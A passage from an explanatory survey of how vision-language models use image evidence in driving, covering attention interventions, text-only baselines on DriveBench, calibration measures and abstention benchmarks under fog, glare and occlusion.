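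The researchers replaced selected features with the average for the same camera and recomputed the path. The plan depended on a small set of locations concentrated along the driving path, even though the strip had received little attention. Attention is therefore not the same as $\rho$. Locations that receive a small share of attention can carry much of the useful evidence, so an attention map may make $\rho$ look lower than it is.

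Measuring attention from the answer to the image also misses visual information that reaches the answer indirectly, through the text tokens. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) took the internal states of the text tokens from a normal run and inserted them into a run whose image was random noise. The model recovered the correct answer, so those states already contained enough visual information to produce it.

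Changing a model's attention directly gives better evidence about cause than observing it. *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (2026) added weight to the visual tokens of nearby traffic in 50 synthetic lane-change scenes. The planned path shifted steadily as the added weight grew, although the paper does not claim that the driving improved. In *Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2025), raising the attention weights on the image reduced hallucination. Attention therefore affects the output, but an attention map is a poor substitute for measuring $\rho$.

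### Degrading only the evidence

A more direct test is to damage only the critical object in an image. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) did this with pictures that contradict expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. It measured how strongly each of 11 open models favored the answer shown in the image over the typical one.

Blurring only the unexpected object lowered the odds of a model giving the answer shown in the image, rather than the expected one, by roughly 45% to 85%, depending on the model. Greying out an equal area elsewhere changed those odds by at most 14%. Blurring the whole image and then restoring only the object raised the share of answers that matched the image by 10 to 35 percentage points on all nine models tested, while restoring an equal area elsewhere had little effect. These results are good evidence that a small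 region of an image can decide a model's answer.

Newer models behave similarly. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon kept the image's answer in 83% to 91% of cases when given only a crop of the object, but in 30% to 51% when given a random crop of the same size.

Cropping a clear image to the object reduced the share of answers that followed the image by 2 to 13 points on eight of nine open models. This was unexpected because the crop removes nearly everything else, so $\rho$ should approach 1 and the model should follow the image more often. The surroundings may help a model recognise the object, in which case cropping lowers $p_{\text{crit}}$ while raising $\rho$. The formula can account for this only if $p_{\text{crit}}$ is allowed to vary.

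The findings carry over only partly to ordinary photographs. Vankadaru and DuTell repeated some tests on three older LLaVA models, using yes/no questions about such photographs. In these tests, turning the relevant object grey changed the answer about as much as turning everything else grey. Even on the unusual pictures, image clarity and the strength of the prior together explained only 3% to 10% of the variation in answers (measured as deviance). Both affect answers, but they do not predict whether a model will get a particular street scene wrong.

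### Averaging or adding

The mixture averages the answers that different objects suggest. Two studies of how VLMs weigh images against other information instead found that evidence adds in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds).

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, paired 2,765 images with passages that supported a different answer. They blurred the images and replaced words in the passages, then predicted the preference of four small models with

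$$s = \beta_T\, e_T + \beta_V\, e_V + \pi_0.$$

Here $s$ is the log-odds of the passage's answer over the image's, $e_T$ and $e_V$ are the evidence from the text and the image, $\pi_0$ is the prior, and the two $\beta$ weights are fitted to each model and dataset. The researchers fitted the weights with at most one source degraded and tested the rule with both degraded. It explained 69% to 86% of the variation, much more than a rule in which the model follows the more confident source. Weights fitted on blurred images also worked on partly blacked-out images, which resemble occlusion.

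Vankadaru and DuTell likewise found that the effects of blur and prior strength add in log-odds, so on that scale blur does the same harm whether the prior is strong or weak.

In the U-turn example, suppose the prior gives a turning car log-odds of −2, or a 12% chance, and a clear image adds 4. The total is +2, or 88%. If rain halves the evidence from the image, the total is 0, or 50%, and if rain removes it, the model returns to the prior's 12%. When evidence is added this way, an irrelevant parked car contributes zero, but in the mixture it takes focus away from the turning car and makes a correct answer less likely.

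The two rules imply different effects of clutter. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025) counted the visual attributes that models mentioned in their written reasoning. More and larger distractors raised the fraction of these attributes that belonged to distractors, and that fraction strongly influenced the final answer. This resembles the mixture, with the fraction corresponding to $1-\rho$. But *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026) cites findings that errors also grow with the number of features objects share. The additive rule would also account for this, since a lookalike can supply evidence for the wrong answer. Barua and colleagues set a passage against an image, so their result does not settle how evidence from objects within one image combines.

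Neither rule separately covers cases where a model locates and encodes the evidence well but then overrides it. *FADE* (2026) traced where this may happen in 50 answers, 10 of them wrong. On average, the attention layers pushed towards the correct answer in both the right and the wrong answers. In the wrong answers, the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, pushed away from the correct answer, and the paper identifies these layers as the source of the language prior. Ten wrong answers are too few to establish this, but it would explain why a model can attend to the right region and still answer wrongly.

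In the mixture, $p_{\text{crit}}$ is low both when an object is overridden and when rain blurs it, but the two cases need different remedies. Vankadaru and DuTell found that restoring the object helped when the image was blurred. On clear images, where there was nothing to restore, sharpening the object or raising its contrast did not reliably help any of the nine models they tested.

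## Correct answers given without looking at the image

A model that relies on its language prior instead of the image will still be right whenever the usual answer is correct. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these answers from ones that depend on the image. Asking the same questions without the image and comparing the two scores can help.

DriveBench, introduced by Xie, Kong and colleagues in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, applies this test to driving. It uses 200 moments from DriveLM, a collection of questions and answers about nuScenes scenes. Six cameras recorded each moment, and each picture comes in one clean and 15 corrupted versions, for a total of 19,200 frames. Of the 20,498 question-answer pairs, 1,261 concern the clean scenes and the rest the corrupted ones. Together with the text-only test, the clean and corrupted versions make 17 settings.

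The questions cover four tasks. Perception questions ask what is in the scene and how an object is moving. Prediction questions ask which objects the car will need to notice next, and planning questions ask what it could safely do. Behaviour questions ask how the car will steer and how fast it will go. Behaviour questions and half of the perception questions are multiple-choice, and the rest require free-text answers.

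GPT-3.5 Turbo was the LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's free-text output. It scored each answer out of 100. On multiple-choice perception questions, the correct option earned 50 points and the explanation could earn up to 50 more.

### Scores on corrupted and black images

The table gives each model's average score on clean images, on corrupted images and in the text-only setting, in that order. For the text-only setting, the researchers sent completely black images with the questions. The 12 models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are out of date.

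| Model | Perception | Prediction | Planning | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35 / 35 / 36 | 51 / 50 / 49 | 76 / 75 / 73 | 45 / 44 / 50 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 23 / 23 / 22 | 22 / 18 / 15 | 29 / 32 / 32 | 14 / 14 / 15 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 23 / 23 / 22 | 37 / 38 / 24 | 34 / 35 / 39 | 33 / 32 / 33 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24 / 20 / 14 | 35 / 36 / 28 | 45 / 44 / 28 | 48 / 39 / 12 |
| InternVL2 8B | 32 / 33 / 34 | 46 / 38 / 49 | 53 / 55 / 35 | 55 / 41 / 20 |
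| Phi-3 | 23 / 24 / 28 | 40 / 37 / 23 | 60 / 61 / 47 | 45 / 45 / 28 |
| Phi-3.5 | 28 / 28 / 28 | 45 / 38 / 5 | 32 / 28 / 46 | 38 / 49 / 39 |
| Oryx 7B | 17 / 16 / 18 | 48 / 47 / 13 | 54 / 56 / 48 | 34 / 34 / 24 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 29 / 28 / 35 | 38 / 40 / 38 | 57 / 55 / 42 | 49 / 48 / 54 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 30 / 27 / 18 | 49 / 43 / 6 | 61 / 63 / 53 | 51 / 50 / 39 |
| DriveLM (driving) | 17 / 16 / 9 | 44 / 40 / 5 | 69 / 68 / 65 | 43 / 40 / 28 |
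| Dolphins (driving) | 10 / 11 / 11 | 33 / 30 / 40 | 53 / 54 / 61 | 9 / 8 / 12 |

At least five of these entries don't match the detailed results in the preprint's appendix. For example, Phi-3's text-only behaviour score is 28 in the main table but 41 in the appendix.

Corrupting the image lowered the score by more than ten points in only one of the 48 combinations of model and task, while a black image did so in about a third. With a black image, GPT-4o kept nearly all of its score on every task, but Qwen2-VL 72B's score on prediction fell from 49 to 6.

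Accuracy on the multiple-choice perception questions shows the same split. When a black image replaced the original, GPT-4o went from 59.0% to 59.5%, Phi-3.5 from 56.5% to 58.5% and Qwen2-VL 7B from 59.0% to 56.5%. Both LLaVA-1.5 models stayed at exactly 50%. Six other models lost between 17 and 37 points. Two of these, InternVL2 and Oryx, lost more than 30 points each but are missing from the paper's main comparison of accuracy with and without the image.

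Only about half of the models do as well without the image as with it. Qwen2-VL 72B scored 23.5% on black images, below the 33% expected from guessing among three options. It probably declined to choose on many questions, which is reasonable when the image is black.

On the behaviour questions, the seven models in that comparison scored between 23% and 37% with clean images, where guessing gives 25%. The score of a model barely above chance can hardly fall any further, so an unchanged score on these questions is little evidence of whether the model uses the image.

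### The comparison with people

People's accuracy on the perception questions fell from 93% on clean images to 53% in darkness and 33% in fog. GPT-4o scored 64% in darkness and 61% in fog, but it also scored about 60% on a black image. Its score in fog, though higher than people's, is therefore no evidence that it used the image.

The human test used only 15 of the 200 moments. A fall from 14 correct answers to 5 in fog is too large to put down to chance, but smaller differences mean little. For example, people answered one more behaviour question correctly in rain than on clean images.

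Human scores also depend on how people view the pictures. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave people the same 960 visual questions under four conditions. Accuracy was 67% when an image flashed for 80 milliseconds before the question appeared, and 81% when people read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. The gap reached 24 points on one of the ten benchmarks. A claim that a model matches human accuracy therefore needs a description of the conditions under which people were tested.

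### Why guessing worked

Road scenes are repetitive. In the DriveLM data, "Going Ahead" is the right answer to 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the car's own behaviour, so a program could get that score by always giving this answer, without using the images. Xie and colleagues found a similar imbalance in BDD-X, another set of driving descriptions, where most of the actions are stopping or going ahead.

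Many questions also contain hints about the answer. A typical question asks how the object at certain coordinates in the front camera is moving. An object near the middle of the front view is often a car in the same lane, which is usually going straight. When given black images, Qwen2-VL 7B gave different answers depending on the camera and position named in the question.

The wording of a question can also give away its answer. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) reports that models can answer over 15% of the items in existing benchmarks without any image. The paper gives the example of a question about what is unusual about the colour of a rose, where a model can rule out red from the word "unusual".

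Scoring free text adds to the problem. Older measures such as ROUGE-L count the words an answer shares with the reference. On prediction questions, DriveLM, which had been trained on answers in the same style, scored far higher than the other models on ROUGE-L but lower than GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL 72B when the LLM judge graded the same answers. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), the report on a newer driving model, also argues that text similarity measures how well a model fits the training data rather than how good its answer is.

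An LLM judge can also give a high score to a plausible but invented answer. One planning question was what the car should do about an object behind it on the left, which was a motorcycle. With the image, Qwen2-VL 72B mistook the motorcycle for a stop sign, advised stopping and got 43 points. With a black image, it guessed that the object was a pedestrian or something stationary, advised slowing down or stopping and got 77. The reference answer was to keep going at the same speed, so both answers were wrong.

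### What remained after rebalancing

Xie and colleagues knew about the imbalance and chose their 200 moments to even out the answers. All the DriveBench scores above come from this rebalanced set, so the 78.6% figure cannot directly explain them.

However, the LLaVA-1.5 models answered "Going Ahead" to every perception question and scored 50%, so about half of the reference answers must still be "Going Ahead". The fair baseline for these questions is therefore 50%, not the 33% expected from random guessing. The best model, Qwen2-VL 72B, scored 60% with clean images, only ten points above that baseline.

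GPT-4o's 59.5% on black images is also above this baseline, and the hints in the questions are a likely reason. With 200 questions, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so changes of two or three points are too small to interpret.

The researchers also removed questions that were confusing or needed several frames to answer. They gave priority to cases GPT-4o could interpret correctly, reasoning that its success showed there were enough visual cues. That reasoning is weak because GPT-4o does equally well on black images. Some of the questions it got right may have stayed in the set because they were easy to guess.

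### Noticing the corruption when asked

The models mainly acknowledged the corruption when a question mentioned it. Xie and colleagues rewrote the perception questions to mention the corruption, for example by referring to a snowy day. Several models then replied that they could not determine how the object was moving. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 13 points on dark images and 9 on foggy ones, and LLaVA-NeXT's fell by about 20 points on average. The LLaVA-1.5 models hardly changed.

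This does not show that the models detected the corruption, because the question mentioned it. A useful control would be to mention fog in a question about a clear image. If a model answered just as cautiously, it would be reacting to the word "fog".

The researchers also asked the models directly which corruption an image had. Qwen2-VL 7B identified weather and lighting problems correctly 77% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 57% of the time. LLaVA-1.5 7B was correct 70% of the time but gave the same answer to every perception question, so recognising snow or darkness had no effect on what it said about the traffic.

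### Controls for a text-only test

Removing the image is a good start, but the result is easy to misread without some other controls:

- **A forced choice.** The model must pick an option even without an image. Otherwise a low score may only mean that it declined to answer.
- **A blank image and a swapped one.** A black frame can look like night or a broken camera. A photograph of a different street keeps the general look of a road scene but removes the evidence for this question.
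- **The majority answer.** The tester should report what a program would score by always giving the most common answer.
- **Balanced options.** Each answer should be correct equally often, and the wording should not favour any of them.

*Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) shows why it matters whether a test forces the model to answer. With the images removed, Gemma-4-12B, a small Google model, got only 3.3% of 2,991 answerable questions right. The test allowed it to abstain, and it did so on 2,884 of them. Abstaining was good behaviour, but it means we can't tell how many answers the model could have guessed. In one small group of questions, it still got 52% right.

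Replacing the image with a different one can reveal guessing that a blank image misses, because a model that gives the usual answer for a night street will repeat it for another night street.

Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues (2026), in *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence*, define two measures that make such comparisons simple. For questions with $K$ options,

$$\text{Blind Gap} = \text{Acc}_{\text{blind}} - \frac{1}{K}, \qquad \text{Visual Gain} = \text{Acc}_{\text{visual}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{blind}}.$$

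The Blind Gap is how far the text-only score exceeds chance, and the Visual Gain is what the image or video adds.

Suppose a test has 1,000 four-option questions about what a vehicle is doing. The vehicle is going ahead in 700 cases and turning left, turning right or stopping in 100 cases each. A model scores 75%, which looks strong compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The table shows how many answers of each kind are correct under different controls.

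| Input | Going ahead (700) | Other actions (300) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, always "going ahead" | 700 | 0 | 70% |
| Question only | 690 | 20 | 71% |
| Question and a different street | 680 | 40 | 72% |
| Question and the right image | 665 | 85 | 75% |

The Blind Gap is 46 points and the Visual Gain is only 4. The correct image adds 3 points over the swapped one.

The last two columns also show why the balance of actions matters. On turns and stops, the image raises accuracy from 7% to 28%, so the model does use it. The overall score hides this because those actions are rare and the model gets slightly worse on the common one. Counting all four actions equally would show a larger gain with the image, from 30% to 45%. Even with the image, though, the model misses more than two thirds of the turns and stops.

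### Newer models and other tests

Korkut and colleagues ran the text-only test on four sets of multiple-choice questions about videos of traffic accidents. The table shows results averaged over four open models with seven or eight billion parameters, including InternVL3.5 and Qwen2.5-VL.

| Question set | Chance | Text only | With video | Visual Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-AU | 20% | 53.3% | 48.6% | −4.6 |
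| AccidentBench | 25% | 30.0% | 33.1% | +3.1 |
| SUTD-TrafficQA | 25% | 30.9% | 42.7% | +11.8 |
| VRU-Accident | 25% | 46.9% | 62.6% | +15.7 |

On MM-AU, all four models did better without the video. One repeated answer is correct 234 times in that set, so a model can score well by preferring familiar phrases. InternVL2.5 got worse as the number of frames rose from 8 to 64 and then 256. The video changed the models' answers, more often for the worse, so their lower scores with it do not mean that they ignored it.

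VRU-Accident has both the largest Visual Gain and a high text-only score, so a set of questions can reward looking and guessing at once.

Removing questions that models can guess is an obvious remedy, but its effectiveness is hard to judge. Korkut and colleagues compared their filter, which also considers whether video helps, with a simpler one called B-Clean, which drops every question that models answer correctly without the video. They report that B-Clean made the Visual Gain strongly negative, at −19.9 points on MM-AU and −10.7 on VRU-Accident. But these figures don't fit their definition of Visual Gain. Their reported accuracies and Blind Gaps imply gains of +8.6 and +30.6 for B-Clean, slightly better than the +7.4 and +25.5 for their filter. B-Clean's gains are partly built in, because it keeps only questions that models fail without the video, and Visual Gain counts those same failures.

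On some question sets, even without filtering, a language model given only the text does no better than guessing. In *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), which asks about long first-person recordings, Qwen3-8B scored 23.8% from the text alone, while guessing among four options would score 25%.

Stronger models can gain a lot from the image. Kang and colleagues tested 20 models on their two-option questions about general scenes and fine detail. Without the image, the models scored between 49% and 60%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With the image, Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash rose from 55% to 94% and OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna from 54% to 88%. The questions are not specific to driving and the images are not deliberately degraded, so these results do not show how either model would do on DriveBench.

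Free-text questions leave less room for guessing. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, asked six open models, including Qwen3.5-9B, ordinary questions about 540 images. The models got 40% to 69% right with the image and 5% to 9% without it. Some of this drop may come from refusals, which count as errors. The researchers did not run the no-image test on closed models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

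The effect has therefore persisted on some question sets, but its size depends heavily on the questions. Recent models clearly use the image when the questions require it.

Mammen and colleagues found that artificial glare cut the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, a newer small model, from 42% to 30% on questions about counting, identifying and comparing objects in nuScenes scenes. The model must have been using visual information that the glare destroyed. On questions from French driving theory tests, its accuracy stayed at about 56% under the same glare. Either the evidence in those pictures survived the glare, or the model had been answering from its knowledge of driving rules. Testing it on the same questions without the pictures would help to tell which.

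## Whether a model knows when the image is too poor

Qwen3.5-9B's extra errors under glare would have mattered less if its confidence had also dropped, because a person or another program could then have set the doubtful answers aside. A tester can get a confidence score from a VLM by prompting it to state one with its answer, or by averaging the probabilities it assigned to its output tokens.

### Three measures of confidence

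Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, then compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers there. Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, write it as

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

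where $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$. The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - y_i)^2.$$

Here $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Lower is better for both measures. A confidence of 50% on every answer gives a Brier score of 0.25, whatever the accuracy.

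The third measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every correct answer ranks above every wrong one.

Suppose three models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. With ten equal bins, the measures come out as follows.

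| Model | Confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| B | 98% on the 60 correct answers, 92% on the 40 wrong ones | 0.36 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| C | 90% on 50 answers (45 correct), 30% on the other 50 (15 correct) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 40 errors. Model B is badly overconfident, yet rejecting every answer below 95% confidence would catch all its errors. The Brier score penalises both faults, so model C scores best, but the score alone doesn't show which fault a model has.

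### Measuring how much the image contributed

Because a language prior can also make a model confident, Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *VAUQ*, combine entropy with a measure of how much the image reduced it. Their method, vision-aware uncertainty quantification, needs no training and works in four steps:

1. Compute the average entropy over the tokens of the model's answer, $H(y \mid v, t)$, where $v$ is the image and $t$ the question.
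2. Add up the attention that the answer paid to each image patch in the middle layers, and remove the patches with the most.
3. Compute the entropy of the same answer again with only the remaining patches, $v_{\text{masked}}$.
4. Combine the two entropies into a score:

$$\text{IS} = H(y \mid v_{\text{masked}}, t) - H(y \mid v, t), \qquad s = H(y \mid v, t) - \alpha\,\text{IS}.$$

A high $s$ marks an answer as doubtful. For example, suppose two answers both have an entropy of 0.3, and removing the key patches raises the first to 1.2 but the second only to 0.35. With $\alpha$ = 1, the scores are −0.6 and 0.25. The second answer is more doubtful because the model is almost as confident in it without the key patches.

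Park and colleagues tested this on pairs of images that either fit or contradict common knowledge. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, entropy alone had an AUROC of 83% on the ordinary images and 48% on the contradictory ones. The combined score raised these to 84% and 70%. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it raised the AUROC on contradictory images from 45% to 60%.

The method has two likely weaknesses on degraded street images. First, it relies on attention to find the evidence, and fog scattered the attention in the examples Wei and colleagues printed. Second, if rain has already erased the evidence, removing the selected patches changes little, so the score falls back to plain entropy, which can be low when the model gives its usual answer.

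### Confidence on degraded driving images

Mammen and colleagues measured both accuracy and confidence for five models with 10 billion parameters or fewer. Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma4-E4B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B are general models. DriveFusionQA-4B is fine-tuned for driving questions, and Alpamayo-1.5-10B is a driving model that also plans paths. Each model answered four sets of questions, first with clean images and then with glare, fog, motion blur and lens occlusion:

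- **DrivingVQA:** 1,000 multiple-choice questions from French driving theory tests.
- **NuScenes-QA-mini:** 1,117 open questions about nuScenes scenes, with GPT-4 as the judge.
- **STRIDE-QA Bench:** 1,000 questions about positions and movement. A distance must be within 25% of the true value and a heading within 10 degrees.
- **Open Spatial Reasoning:** 50 multiple-choice questions about depth and layout in single images.

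Glare did the most damage on NuScenes-QA-mini. The table gives percentages for clean images, then for images with glare.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC of VAUQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1 / 29.5 | 49.5 / 63.4 | 67.0 / 60.0 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0 / 29.8 | 54.7 / 63.3 | 63.5 / 55.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5 / 37.2 | 29.5 / 40.4 | 64.7 / 52.1 |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0 / 45.1 | 19.1 / 21.9 | 51.7 / 55.2 |
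| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3 / 36.4 | 23.8 / 22.0 | 61.6 / 54.9 |

If a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, Qwen3.5-9B's average confidence was 91.6% on clean images and 92.9% under glare. Its Brier scores (out of 100) are consistent with these figures. They were 47.5 on clean images and 60.0 under glare, and a model with 92% confidence in every answer would score about 49 and 60. So its accuracy fell by nearly 13 points while its confidence stayed near 92%, and a user who saw only the confidence would have had no warning of the drop.

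The AUROC figures evaluate the VAUQ score, while the ECE figures evaluate a separate confidence signal from the same model. The AUROC figures may also understate how well VAUQ can perform, because Mammen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 2, while Park and colleagues got their best results with values between 0.5 and 1.5.

No corruption changed any model's accuracy on DrivingVQA by more than 2.2 points, but AUROC was between 48.7% and 57.3% throughout, even on clean images. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of AUROC is about 1.8 points, and 18 of the 25 values lie within two standard errors of chance (50%). Only Alpamayo was clearly above chance in every condition.

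Stable accuracy, good calibration and the ability to flag errors can therefore come apart:

- Accuracy can stay stable because the model did not need the image, or because it loses some correct answers and gains others by luck.
- Calibration compares averages. DriveFusionQA-4B had the lowest ECE on DrivingVQA, between 11% and 14%, but its AUROC was between 49% and 51%, much like model A in the example.
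- Flagging errors depends on the ranking of individual answers. On NuScenes-QA-mini, glare slightly improved DriveFusionQA-4B's accuracy and ECE, while its AUROC fell by nearly 7 points.

On STRIDE-QA Bench, accuracy was at most 20%. The AUROC for LLaVA-OneVision-7B was between 34% and 41%, so VAUQ tended to rate the model's wrong answers as more reliable than its correct ones. The 50 spatial questions are too few to draw firm conclusions about any of these measures.

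### Stated and internal confidence

A model's stated confidence can be a less reliable sign of its errors than the probabilities it computes. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared the two on 100 food photographs with four answer options each, using six kinds of degradation at three strengths. Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence averaged between 87% and 90% in every condition. Under the strongest glare, where the model made 13 errors, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.91 for the average token probability.

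The internal signal was similarly strong in most other conditions, although some of those figures are based on very few errors, including only one on clean images.

Both signals failed in severe darkness, which Ferdous simulated by cutting the brightness to 15% and adding noise. Accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, but the stated confidence fell by only 3 points and the internal confidence by 6. The AUROC of the internal signal dropped to 0.62, with a confidence interval that includes the chance level of 0.5. SmolVLM, the other model in the study, failed in the same condition.

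Rescaling the confidences did not fix this. An adjustment fitted on clean images cut the ECE on those images from 0.090 to 0.002 but raised it in severe darkness from 0.650 to 0.756. Ferdous therefore recommends checking image quality before the model runs. Such a check would catch a dark image but not an occluded object in a sharp image.

These models are small and the photographs show food. But Borszukovszki and colleagues also found overconfidence in earlier tests of GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, and it tended to grow as the corruption got stronger. In one example, GPT-4 Vision recognised the tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. After the researchers added noise to the image, it answered that there was nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence.

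### Coverage, error and the price of a refusal

Abstention means declining to answer because the image does not support an answer. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) describes the standard approach, selective prediction, in which a selection function determines whether to output the model's answer or abstain. Coverage is the share of questions that get an answer, and risk is the average loss on those questions, which here is the error rate.

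In the earlier example, all three models have a 40% error rate at full coverage. If model C abstains whenever its confidence is below 50%, its coverage falls to 50% and its error rate to 10%. Model B makes no errors at 60% coverage if its cut-off is 95%. Model A has no useful cut-off because all its answers have the same confidence. The trade-off between coverage and error therefore depends on how well confidence ranks the answers, which AUROC measures.

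Calibration matters when someone has to choose the cut-off in advance. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-w$. Answering with a probability $p$ of being right earns $p - w(1-p)$ on average, so it pays only if

$$p > \frac{w}{1+w}.$$

With ordinary accuracy scoring, the penalty $w$ for an error is 0, so a model should always guess. If an error loses four times as many points as a correct answer earns, the model should answer only when its confidence is above 80%. If Qwen3.5-9B's confidence under glare was close to 92% on every question, it would never abstain under this rule. With 29.5% of its answers correct, it would score 0.295 − 4 × 0.705 = −2.5 per question, compared with 0 for abstaining.

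Testers score refusals differently. Borszukovszki and colleagues counted a refusal as neither correct nor wrong, which favours a model that declines the hard questions. Mammen and colleagues seem to have left out some of Alpamayo's answers to the 50 spatial questions, since its accuracy of 28.9% on clean images matches 13 correct answers out of 45, but no whole number of correct answers out of 50 gives that figure.

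*Seeing without Looking* (2026) shows that one model can look far worse than another by accuracy but safer by the number of wrong answers. Under the heaviest noise, LLaVA answered all 300 questions and got 74% right, leaving 78 wrong answers. Gemma3 got only 13% right, but it declined 78% of the questions and gave only about 27 wrong answers. When Gemma3 did answer, it was right only about 60% of the time, so its refusals did not make its remaining answers reliable.

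### Offering a way out

A multiple-choice test needs an option such as "cannot determine" for images that are too poor to judge. If fog hides a car, "cannot determine" is correct and "target absent" is false, because the car is still in the street. A test that offers only "target absent" would reward a model for concluding that the road is empty when the image is too poor to tell.

*Dr. No* (2026) describes two benchmarks with other kinds of unanswerable question. MM-UPD removes the correct answer from the options, or makes the options or the image incompatible with the question. Its dual accuracy requires a model to answer the solvable version of a question and abstain on the unsolvable one, so a model cannot score well by always answering or always declining. UNK-VQA includes an explicit "Unanswerable" option. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) instead tests whether models abstain without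 any hint in the prompt, which is closer to ordinary use.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, tested whether models decline to answer when furniture hides an object. They used computer-generated rooms and asked about the object's position, depth and size, with "Cannot determine" as an option. That option was correct when less than 5% of the object was visible. A question about whether the object was visible still had a definite answer.

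| Model | Correct on answerable questions | Correct on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.7% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.3% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.2% | 8.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 62.9% | 8.3% |

GPT-4o abstained most readily and did worst on the answerable questions, while GPT-5-mini did the opposite. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models often improve at abstaining by becoming more cautious generally. However, Gemini 3 Flash came second of the eight models on both answerable and unanswerable questions, so a model can do fairly well at both.

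Prompting GPT-5-mini to check visibility before answering raised its score on unanswerable questions from 8.4% to 30.4% but lowered it on answerable ones from 66.2% to 54.7%. At those rates, overall accuracy improves only if more than about a third of the questions are unanswerable. The prompt could still be useful when the share is smaller if a wrong answer does more harm than a refusal.

*Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* pairs each question with two sets of nuScenes images, only one of which contains enough evidence to answer it. Gemma-4-12B answered 67% correctly with enough evidence and abstained on 69% without it, but did both on only 44% of the pairs. Qwen3-VL-8B did both on 17%. On questions about whether something was moving, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 83% correctly with enough evidence but did both on only 1% of the pairs, because it nearly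 always gave an answer even when the images could not show motion.

Training on such pairs raised Qwen3-VL-8B's success from 17% to 83%, so small models can learn to abstain. But the researchers removed evidence by withholding camera views or moments in time, without changing image quality. A model that learns to abstain when a view is missing could still answer confidently in fog.

In *ObsDriveBench*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models whether an object was fully, partly or not at all observable to the camera in real recordings that include fog, rain, sleet and snow. GPT-5 was right 49% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 64%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had helped to produce the reference labels, which may have favoured it, although people checked the questions afterwards.

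When asked for a cautious fallback action, the same two models chose correctly 92% and nearly 100% of the time. Yan and colleagues take this as a sign that models recognise uncertainty without knowing where the risk lies. The scores could also be high because the cautious option is usually correct. Asking for a fallback action in scenes that need no caution would help separate these explanations.

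### Questions on which people disagree

Some questions about a street have no single answer, even with a perfect photograph. Residents may disagree, for example, about whether a square looks comfortable or inclusive. In *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated*, Mushkani (2026) argues that tests should report such disagreement, and people's decisions not to answer, as results in their own right.

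*Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?* (Mushkani, 2025) compares descriptions by people and by seven VLMs of 100 street scenes from Montreal, half of them photographs and half synthetic images. Twelve people from seven community organisations described the scenes along 30 dimensions, from seating and vegetation to overall impression, and the models filled in the same form. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average match with the human consensus ranged from 0.16 for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.31 for Claude Sonnet. Where several labels could apply, the match was the number of labels the model shared with the consensus divided by the total number of distinct labels chosen by either.

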